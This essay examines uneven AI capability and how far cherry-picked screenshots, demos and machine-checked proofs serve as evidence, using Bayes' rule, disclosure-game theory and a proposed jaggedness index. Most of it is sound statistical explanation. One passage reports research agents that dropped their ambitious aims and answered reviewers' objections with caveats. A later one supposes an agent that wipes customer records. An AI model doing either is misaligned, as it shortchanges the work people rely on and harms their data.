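# Viral failures and impressive demos as evidence about uneven AI capability

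## Uneven AI capability and the examples people share

Much of the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) relies on examples. An example here is one reported output of an AI system, good or bad, that someone offers as evidence of what AI can do, such as a screenshot of a silly answer or the announcement of a new theorem. AI systems do some very hard things well and fail at some things that most people find easy, so genuine examples can support either a low or a high opinion of them.

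Reports from 2026 include extreme examples of both success and failure. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's language model, and had written it out in Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows logically from the definitions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). A day later the Lean community declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). On November 23 Anthropic and its rival OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation. Researchers had considered it a warm-up for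 the P versus NP problem since the late 1970s, as Aaronson (2026) recalled in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had announced with the words "at long last" that its chatbot ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry", and TechRadar (2026) reported that users promptly got it to miscount the r's in "cranberry".

The comparison is a little unfair, because the models came from different companies and different months, and an expert was steering Claude. But the mixture of strength and weakness is not limited to this pair. It has a name, a short history and, since January 2026, a proposed unit of measurement.

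### From prompt to answer

ChatGPT and Claude are chatbots built on large language models. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, explains how these models work in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). A language model is a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and computes, for every word in its vocabulary, the probability that this word comes next. During training, the network receives text with the last word missing. Mitchell's example is a sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he… The word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" almost none. After each guess, a separate program adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Repeating this over a vast amount of text produces a model that writes fluently. Turning it into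 a chatbot takes further training, much of it from people who compare several answers to the same question and pick the best.

The text that a user gives the model is the prompt. The model answers by extending the prompt piece by piece, and the software usually draws each piece at random according to the model's probabilities. Because of this process, called sampling, the same prompt can produce a right answer in one run and a wrong answer in the next, and a screenshot shows only one run. Many chatbots also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out a long stretch of working before answering. This takes more time and money and tends to help on problems with several steps. Two people who both "asked ChatGPT" may therefore have used different modes.

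Researchers mostly test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring them. GSM-8K, for instance, has over eight thousand elementary school math word problems, and FrontierMath has several hundred math problems of up to research level. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right.

### Skeptics and enthusiasts

A skeptic here is someone who rates present AI capability low, and an enthusiast is someone who rates it high. Either may fear AI or welcome it. People tend to confuse how capable someone thinks AI is with how they feel about it, assuming that anyone alarmed about AI must think it a sham, or that anyone impressed by it must be selling it.

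People who fear powerful AI often have a high estimate of what it can do. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, running programs as they go) were doing three days of work for every one done by its human researchers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, covered this claim and also reported that the company's chief scientist called AI an "alien mind", warned of the dangers and hoped for a slowdown. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had noticed the general pattern a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they wrote that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as a potentially superintelligent being. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, add that some of the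 industry's strongest critics picture the same all-powerful superintelligence as many of its chief executives, and therefore put their effort into slowing it down. People who are skeptical of AI's abilities can also fear it, because a system that does a job badly endangers whoever depends on that job.

The famous disagreements don't divide people neatly either. Mitchell contrasts Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever with Yann LeCun, all three pioneers of the field. Sutskever has argued that predicting the next word well requires an understanding of the world, and that models have acquired one. LeCun wrote in 2022, with the philosopher Jacob Browning, that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Someone could accept that claim about the method's limits and still be thoroughly impressed by current systems. Sutskever also argued in 2025 that these models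 "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is fundamental.

### The idea of jaggedness

The observation that AI has uneven capabilities is older than language models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) begins its history of the idea with Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers needed relatively little calculation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for perception, which people manage without noticing. In 2020 the developers of GPT-3, an early large language model, found that it handled complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

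The term "jagged frontier" dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues used it to describe the results of a field experiment with management consultants. The frontier separates tasks that AI can take over from tasks that it cannot. In the consultants' work, how hard a task looked to a person did not predict which side it was on. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) cites the economist Joshua Gans as crediting the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. By November 2026, OpenAI had applied "jagged frontier" to its own product, using the phrase as the subtitle of *Research acceleration* (2026).

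Jaggedness is an uneven profile of abilities, with strengths and weaknesses in different places from a typical human's. It is harder to predict than the pattern in Moravec's paradox, which came with a rule of thumb that reasoning takes machines little computation and perception takes a lot. Proving a theorem and counting the letters in a word both seem to involve manipulating symbols, so the rule doesn't help predict that a model might prove the theorem but miscount the letters.

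Mitchell puts the missing warning at the centre of her account. Among people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things. Among AI systems it often fails to, and the errors turn up where nobody thought to look. One of her cases comes from researchers at Apple, who took problems from a standard mathematics benchmark and inserted a remark with no bearing on the answer. A boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190 however small the kiwis are. Every model that the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. (Those models are old by now, and the finding should not be read as a score for current ones.)

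Mitchell argues that an exam written for humans, such as the bar exam, rests on assumptions about humans, including that the candidate has not memorized large portions of the internet. A model's pass may therefore predict much less about its other legal abilities than a lawyer's pass does. She concludes that AI systems' internal models of the world, if they have any, are unlike ours. The evidence for that conclusion is good, but it is weaker evidence that the systems are worse than people overall, since a mind that worked differently from ours would make strange errors at any level of ability.

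### A measure of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues propose a way to put a number on all this. Take a set of tasks. For each task, find the average score μ of some group of humans and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely their scores spread around the average. If the model scores x, compute

z = (x − μ) / σ

This z-score is the number of human standard deviations by which the model beats the human average, or falls short of it when z is negative. On some tasks a machine is so far ahead that z would be enormous and would swamp everything else, so Morris and colleagues clip it at a limit C. With C = 3, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all N tasks:

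J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where z̄ is their mean. J runs from 0 to C. A value of 0 means a perfectly smooth profile, and smooth is no compliment: a system that fell exactly one standard deviation short of people at everything would have J = 0. The mean carries the level of ability and J carries only the unevenness.

Their worked example uses two tests and two generations of Google's Gemini model. One test is the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

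| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 75% | 0.47 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in roughly the top 3 percent of the human group in mathematics and the bottom 16 percent in visual reasoning. J is the standard deviation of the z-scores, which for two tasks is half the distance between them. That distance was 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so J was about 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the distance was 1.81 and J was 0.91, while the mean z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38. The newer model did better on both tests, and its scores were more even because it gained more in visual reasoning,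 where its predecessor was weak.

Morris and colleagues offer this strictly as an illustration, and J depends heavily on which two tests are used. If a second mathematics contest replaced the puzzles, most of the jaggedness would probably vanish, with no change in the model. The human baselines also differ, since the one for mathematics is an expert group and the one for the puzzles is the general population. If ordinary adults had taken the AIME, Gemini 2.5 Pro might well have reached the limit of 3, and J would then have been 2.01. The tests also have ceilings. The AIME has fifteen questions, so z cannot exceed 2.50 there, and full marks on the puzzles give only 1.57. A model that made no mistakes on either test would therefore still have a J of 0.47. A serious profile would need many tasks, selected by some principle. Morris and colleagues discuss drawing them from theories of human cognition,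 catalogues of practical skills, or records of what people use AI for. Each choice would give a different J for the same model.

The measure deliberately uses a human baseline. Everyone is better at some tasks than others, and so is the average over many people. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as that average counts as smooth on this measure. Jaggedness therefore describes how a machine compares with us, and "easy" in "AI fails at easy things" means easy for a human. Measured against a pocket calculator, people would be very jagged, because they can recognize a friend from behind in a crowd but cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. The baseline also assumes that neither the humans nor the model use tools. A model given a program that counts letters no longer has that weakness, though its weights are unchanged.

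### Where the unevenness comes from

Researchers have proposed several causes, which may well operate together. One is that the training text covers some subjects at length and others hardly at all, often because everyone knows them too well to write them down. Mitchell reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. She takes this as a strong sign that the earlier problems were in its training data.

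A second kind of training, reinforcement learning, also favors some skills over others. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. This is straightforward when a machine can check the result, as with code or arithmetic. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics and notes that it is harder to apply where success is less well defined. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may make models more uneven because it improves them at particular tasks, but they don't measure the effect.

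Tsiokos found similar unevenness in a tiny network trained on an artificial game. Weights land in five slots, and the network must predict what comes next, which depends only on the total in slot 1. After training, Tsiokos used a simple statistical method to try to recover all five totals from inside the network. It recovered the total in slot 1 with 97 to 98 percent accuracy, and the other totals with 5 to 10 percent. The network had learned the part of the arithmetic that training rewarded and little of the rest. Its predictions were nearly perfect on average, but on sequences Tsiokos constructed to test it, they were off by as much as a quarter of the total probability. These networks are far smaller than a chatbot, and Tsiokos leaves open whether large models behave the same way.

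Another cause of uneven capability is the form in which a model receives a question. A person reading "cranberry" sees nine letters, while a language model receives numbers that stand for words or chunks of words, and has to have learned how they are spelled. Similarly, the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-1 usually reach a language model as rows of digits. The previous cause, a shortage of checkable answers, does not explain why a model miscounts letters, because a letter count is very easy to check.

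For larger tasks, the most important distinction may be whether success is easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks where it is and performance on open-ended ones. The computer-checked proofs of November 2026 are easy to check, since a machine can confirm a finished proof however hard it was to find. For open-ended tasks, Kapoor and colleagues cite their own group's experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The group gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one paper per agent, with six days, $3,000 for model use and further computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped their most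 ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. When automated reviewers objected to a finding, the agents added caveats instead of looking for a better one.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading. However, a rerun of one question with a different model and different software gave much the same result, and separate evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also supports the finding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added more open-ended work to METR's tests. Newsroom America reports that none of the evaluations that models designed for METR's researchers were useful to them, while some capabilities kept improving exponentially. The existence of a gap seems well supported, but it is harder to establish that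 the gap is growing, because that requires measuring both sides at two dates. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues measured one side at one date.

The difference between verifiable and open-ended work does not explain all the unevenness either. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that its own agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25 percent of jobs that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. The agents' estimated success rate was lower on the coding jobs even though code is the standard example of checkable work.

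It is unclear whether AI capability will stay uneven. Morris and colleagues expect this jaggedness to last, but they allow that it may be limited to one stage of development, and that a sufficiently advanced system could find its own weaknesses and correct them through training.

### Four claims an example may have to carry

People who post an example usually want it to support a broader claim about whether something is possible, how often it works, how broad the ability is, or how fast things are changing. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A reader who takes the miscounted "cranberry" as a sign that progress has stalled is judging the speed of change from a single output. Someone who concludes from the Riemann proof that AI can now do the whole of a mathematician's job is treating evidence that one task is possible as evidence of broad ability.

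OpenAI's figures for its agents show the differences between capability, reliability, breadth and change. Suppose an engineer posts the record of an agent that finished a three-hour research task without help. The post is evidence of capability, which is what a system can do at least sometimes under good conditions. Reliability is how often the system succeeds when people repeat the request or vary it slightly, and measuring it requires knowing how many attempts the engineer chose from. EconoTimes gives OpenAI's estimate for October 2026, when agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Measuring breadth requires a comparison across kinds of work, such as the 79 percent against the 25 percent. Measuring change requires the same figure from an earlier date, and in March the 46 percent had been 23 percent. The post contains none of these numbers. An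 engineer could also have easily found a failure to post, since more than half of the attempts in October were unsuccessful.

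## What one selected example can and cannot show

A patient person or a large crowd will also find failures much rarer than those of OpenAI's agents, though it takes longer. Most screenshots and demos are selected examples, meaning that somebody shows them because of how they turned out. The strength of such an example as evidence depends on how long people searched for it, and elementary probability gives the exact relation.

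### The chance of finding one

Suppose that a model fails on a share f of all tries, and that the tries are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds on the next. One try goes well with probability 1 − f. All of n tries go well with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. In every other case the searcher comes away with something to post, so

P(at least one failure in n tries) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

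If a model fails 1 percent of the time, someone looking for a failure has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one in 500 tries (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). They will find five on average, so they can usually pick the most embarrassing one.

Replacing f with the success rate s gives the probability of at least one success in n tries, 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. A model that succeeds at a task 1 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. Someone who tries often enough and shows only one result can therefore make a model that is right 99 percent of the time look incompetent, or one that is wrong 99 percent of the time look impressive.

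The search can also be spread across many people. If 3,000 people each ask one question of a model that errs once in a thousand answers, the chance that at least one of them sees an error is again 95 percent. That person can truthfully say, "I only tried it once." To judge the example, a reader needs the denominator, the number of attempts from which it came, but neither the reader nor the poster knows that it is 3,000.

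### What the example is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule tells a reader how far to change a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 20 percent or 1 percent on ordinary questions. Somebody draws one question at random, and the model gets it wrong. That result is 20 times as likely at the higher failure rate, so the odds become 20 to 1, and the reader should be about 95 percent sure that the model has the higher rate. Now suppose the same wrong answer came from somebody who tried 500 questions looking for a failure. Finding at least one was practically certain at the higher rate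 and had a probability of 99.3 percent at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.007, so the reader's probability that the model has the higher rate rises only from 50 percent to 50.2 percent.

| Tries made | Chance of a failure if the rate is 20% | Chance of a failure if the rate is 1% | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability for the 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 20 | 95% |
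| 10 | 89% | 9.6% | 9.3 | 90% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 39% | 2.5 | 72% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 1.007 | 50.2% |

A selected example becomes weaker evidence gradually, as the number of tries behind it grows. Someone who finds an error within ten ordinary questions has learned a good deal, and it would be wrong to dismiss the example just because it took some searching. The same arithmetic applies to successes. If an enthusiast makes 300 tries, at least one success is only 1.05 times as likely with a success rate of 20 percent as with a rate of 1 percent.

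A reader rarely knows n, and that uncertainty weakens the evidence more than one might guess. Suppose a user is equally likely to have asked one question or 500, and everyone who gets a failure posts one. The user will have a failure to post 60 percent of the time with the 20 percent model and 50.2 percent of the time with the 1 percent model. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.2, much closer to the 1.007 for 500 questions than to the 20 for one question. With the 1 percent model, 99 percent of the posts come from users who asked 500 questions, because they nearly always find a failure and users who asked one question rarely do.

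A long search for failures can produce very strong evidence only if it finds none. If 500 tries had produced no failures, the odds in favor of the better model would have been more than 10⁴⁶ to 1, but hardly anyone posts a result like that.

As a rule of thumb, finding a failure in n tries is strong evidence against failure rates far below 1 in n, but it barely helps distinguish between rates far above 1 in n. With enough tries, people can therefore keep finding failures in every new generation of models even as the failure rate falls.

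### When failures cluster

All of this assumes that tries are independent and share one failure rate, but real failures cluster on particular prompts. In an extreme case, a model always fails on 1 percent of questions and never on the others. Someone who asks it 500 different questions, drawn at random, still has a 99.3 percent chance of finding a failure. Someone who draws one question at random and asks it 500 times has a 1 percent chance of seeing 500 failures and a 99 percent chance of seeing none.

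In a milder case, the model fails 2 percent of the time on half of the questions and never on the other half. Its overall failure rate is again 1 percent, but 500 repetitions of one randomly drawn question produce a failure only about half the time. Whenever failure rates differ between questions, repeating a single question finds a failure less often than the formula predicts. Five hundred rewordings of one riddle fall between repeating one question and asking 500 unrelated ones, and may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent tries. Repeated trials of one question, such as those testers have run with the viral car wash question, measure reliability on that question.

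Clustering makes failures easier to find for someone who knows where to look. An adversarial prompt is a question that someone chooses because they expect the model to get it wrong. That person may need only one try and may report it honestly. But if the 20 percent model and the 1 percent model both fail on this kind of question, the failure was about equally probable with either, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, not 20. Knowing a model's weak spots weakens the evidence as much as several hundred tries would, and a reader who asks only "how many times did you try?" will miss this.

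### Numbers that restore the information

A poster can repair most of the damage by giving the denominator. Suppose the screenshot comes with the words "5 failures in 500 tries", the questions having come at random. For k failures in n independent tries, the likelihood ratio between the two models is

(0.20 / 0.01)ᵏ × (0.80 / 0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With k = 5 and n = 500, the result favors the 1 percent model by more than 10³⁹ to 1. The screenshot was uninformative on its own, but the full set of results that includes it is overwhelming evidence that the model is reliable.

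The two models can also be compared by the number of tries up to the first failure. A model with failure rate f first fails on try n with probability f(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹, so the likelihood ratio is 20 × (0.80 / 0.99)ⁿ⁻¹. A failure on the first try again gives a ratio of 20 in favor of the worse model. On the fifteenth try, the ratio is almost exactly 1. A first failure on the fiftieth try favors the better model by about 1,700 to 1, so a complaint that it took fifty tries to make a model fail is evidence of the model's reliability.

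Critics do sometimes report their denominators. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested GPT-3 with a prompt that offered "Yo be real" as a reply to nonsense and "I don't know" as a reply to questions it couldn't answer. GPT-3 gave the first reply to three meaningful questions and the second to several easy ones. Davis wrote that these were all the examples run with that prompt, and listed the good answers along with the bad. A reader can therefore count, which nobody can do with a lone screenshot. (Davis still chose the questions, and partly to test a prediction that the model would fail this way, so the count is not a failure rate for ordinary use.)

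A test that finds no failures can still show how high the failure rate is likely to be at most. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a rule for surgeons who report operations without a single complication, which the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. If none of n patients suffers the complication, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. This "rule of three" follows from the search formula. If the complication rate is f, the probability of a clean record is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when f is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty.

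Thirty flawless answers are thus compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent, and 300 with a rate of 1 percent. The rule also works for successes. Someone who has tried 300 times to get a model to do something and never succeeded may conclude that the success rate is probably below 1 percent, but not that it is zero. Selection can spoil this evidence too. If twenty people each test a model with a failure rate of 1 percent 300 times, the chance that at least one of them sees no failure is about 63 percent. A reader who hears only from that person will apply the rule of three to an unusually lucky result.

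### Filtered evidence

The calculations so far used simple assumptions about the searcher. A more general treatment starts from the process that brought the evidence to the reader. *Filtered evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the standard account.

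In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to lie, but not to leave things out. The arguer mentions that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds do have blue stamps more often than empty ones. If buyers raise their estimate of the probability of a diamond with every such fact, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can make them believe anything, but ignoring all of these facts wastes true and relevant information.

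A selected example can be weighed by treating what the arguer did as the evidence. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third, both equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. That same report can imply almost any probability that the coin favors heads, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips, each head doubles the odds, and the probability is 89 percent. If the speaker picks three heads to report whenever there are at least three, it is 59 percent. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and it is 6 percent.

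The same approach lets a reader learn from what is missing. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky describes how the buyer's belief should change as the arguer talks. It starts at one half and rises with each good point, because each rules out the possibility that the arguer had fewer. It drops sharply when the arguer says "Therefore" and stops, because the buyer now knows that there are no more points to come. Another commenter added that the buyer would learn nothing from the silence if lightning had killed the arguer in mid-speech. Similarly, if a company spends weeks on a launch video and shows only one task, the absence of others is evidence that it had no more good ones to show. The absence of further examples is weaker evidence when a user posts a single screenshot, since the user may not have tried to find more.

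Yudkowsky also warns against using the idea to dismiss every unwelcome fact. For someone who already knows the best evidence for their own side, hearing the other side's evidence is no reason to expect more in their favor, and they are left with "the uncomfortable facts themselves". Courts rely on hearing lawyers from both sides, and Yudkowsky thinks two opposed clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer. That is too hopeful for AI examples. If a model's success rate on a task is anywhere between 1 and 99 percent, a skeptic and an enthusiast with 500 tries each will both almost certainly find the example they want. Hearing both of them therefore rules out only success rates very close to 0 or 100 percent.

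### Reading what a seller leaves out

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives a theory of this inference from silence. In its example, a seller has a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Economists call this result unraveling. A seller with a full box gains by revealing it, so buyers infer that a silent seller has at most 99 apples. That gives a seller with 99 a reason to disclose, and so on down until every seller discloses the exact number.

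Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and may conceal some but not misreport any. The buyer suspects that whatever the salesman withholds is bad, so the salesman does best to withhold nothing. Milgrom then supposes that the buyer has time to look at only k of the N. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing), the salesman always shows the k most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst of those. This describes a demo reel fairly well. A viewer who knows N can correct for the selection. For example, if the quality of a model's outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of one averages 50, the best of nine averages 90, and the best of 99 averages 99.

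Selection may even help a viewer who expects it. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) prove in *Strategic Sample Selection* that for some kinds of random error, including the bell curve, selected evidence is more informative to such a viewer than unselected evidence. The best of several noisy results is too high on average, but it varies less than a single unselected result, and a viewer who knows the average excess can subtract it.

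By this reasoning, a reader should assume the worst about any demo that comes without a success rate. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, opens with investors watching an "impressive demonstration" of a firm's new technology. But unraveling needs strong conditions. The buyer in Milgrom's first model can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", whereas readers of AI examples cannot check how many times the poster tried. Milgrom suggested modeling this by making N random and unverifiable, but left that work to others. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) sums up several of the models that followed, reporting that unraveling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove a lack of it. Readers then cannot distinguish an honest poster who tried once from a dishonest one who tried 500 times.

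The cost of disclosing can also stop unraveling, though *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that it must exceed what the sender would gain by disclosing. A company whose test software already logs every run can publish the count with little effort, so its silence is suspicious. Casual users have kept no count and gain little by giving one, so their silence is much less suspicious. Unraveling can also fail when the receiver has only a few actions to choose from, according to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022). If a viewer can only subscribe or not, a company with a very good model has no need to distinguish itself from one whose model is just good enough to win the subscription.

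Even when people know N, the number of results an example was selected from, they don't fully correct for it. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a sender saw N noisy signals about a hidden value and could show up to K of them to a receiver, who had to estimate the value. The sender wanted a high estimate. K was 1 or 3, N was equal to K, 10 or 50, and both players knew both numbers. Receivers grew more skeptical as N rose, as they should, but their estimates were too high in every version of the game. They did fairly well when the evidence was unselected and made larger errors when the sender had concealed or selected some of it. A minority of senders refused to show high signals when the true value was low. Readers of social media have a harder task because nobody tells them N.

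People also pass examples on to one another. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a chain of people who each see some evidence, inherit what the previous person chose to pass on, and want the next person to believe something, such as that hard work pays. They can drop evidence but can't forge it. As messages become almost certain to get through, people drop all but the most favorable kind of evidence. This is because each additional good story also reveals another period from which bad stories may have been dropped, and only the best stories outweigh that. The model is about parents and managers, and it applies to arguments over AI screenshots only by analogy. Still, it gives a reason to expect that better channels for sharing will not by themselves produce a fairer sample.

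### Claims that one example can settle

One genuine success refutes a claim like "AI cannot do this", even if someone searched through many attempts to find it. If a model cannot do a task at all, its success rate s is zero, so the probability of finding at least one success in n attempts, 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, is zero for every n.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP from November 2026 are a very clear case of a selected example. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured, in effect, that the permanent of a square table of numbers is far harder to calculate than the determinant. Both are sums of products of the table's entries, and the permanent differs only in leaving out the minus signs. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that no short recipe of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), the best lower bound on the length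 of such a recipe had not moved beyond the order of m² log m, for a table with m rows, in over forty years. Claude proved that the length grows faster than every polynomial. Its paper runs to 70 pages, with a Lean version of roughly 73,000 lines, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI's proof, which took a different approach, followed less than four hours later.

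The number of attempts that failed before these succeeded does not affect whether the theorem is true. ScienceNet, a Chinese news site, ran a headline in August saying that Anthropic had tried the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but that failure does not weaken the November proof. A proof differs from most impressive outputs because readers can check it without knowing how it was found. A reader of a chat transcript must consider whether the user supplied the answer, the model had seen it in training, or somebody edited the screenshot, and any of these may be likelier than the feat itself. To accept a Lean proof, a reader needs only to trust the checker and confirm that the stated theorem and its definitions mean what they should.

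The proofs show that skeptics were wrong to say AI could never do research mathematics, but they don't show how reliably it can do so or on how wide a range of problems. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Varun Kanade at Oxford thinks the classic P versus NP problem will still need new mathematical methods. The claim that AI can't do research mathematics dependably is about its success rate, which can't be calculated without the number of attempts. No one outside the companies knows how many other conjectures the same models attempted that month.

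A single failure likewise refutes the claim that a system never errs, but few people claim that of any AI system. It is more useful against very strong claims of reliability. Suppose a vendor promises no more than one error in a million, and a customer finds an error in 500 tries. If the promise were true, the chance of this would be at most about 1 in 2,000, so the error is strong evidence against the promise even though the customer selected the example.

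A harmful act can matter even when it is very rare. Eypasch and colleagues give the examples of plane crashes and surgeons cutting bile ducts, which should not happen but do. Suppose an agent wipes a customer's records once in 100,000 jobs. A firm that runs a million jobs should expect ten such losses. By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 clean test runs to show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, so the first accident may well happen before any practical amount of testing could reveal the risk. An investigator can often find the cause from that one accident, because it leaves a record of what the agent did and which permissions allowed it. But one accident can't show that the agent is more dangerous than the employee who would otherwise do the job, because that requires counting the employee's accidents as well.

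### Abilities that don't show

A single failure does not prove that a model can't do something. In July 2020 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) told GPT-3 users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Most of the time when GPT-3 had "failed", Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, and concluded that "the failure was mine".

The discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* opens with the argument that people cherry-pick, sharing interesting transcripts but not boring failures. The reply is that bad prompting misrepresents what the model can do far more than cherry-picking does. It argues that selection can make an output that occurs once in a hundred tries look typical, whereas a bad prompt can entirely prevent an output that would otherwise occur every time. It adds that critics like sharing bad samples even more than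 enthusiasts like sharing good ones. Both effects are real, and the reply is right that they aren't symmetrical. But its numbers are rhetorical, and it dates from a time when models depended much more on the wording of the prompt.

Gwern's remark that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge holds only when luck and help from the user are poor explanations for the result, as they are for a 70-page proof. A model that guesses at a yes-or-no question has a 99.9 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries, and a user who keeps rewording the question until the right answer appears has supplied the knowledge.

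Philosophers and psychologists have long explained some failures by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the pair in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". Babies also know something about gravity, even though their clumsy hands drop toys. When psychologists showed them puppet shows in which objects floated without support, they stared longer, as if surprised.

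Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, and an anxious student can perform badly despite being competent. They argue that researchers allow for both possibilities with people, but almost always allow only for the first with models. They call the mistake of treating every failure as a lack of ability "auxiliary oversight", and describe several other causes of failure.

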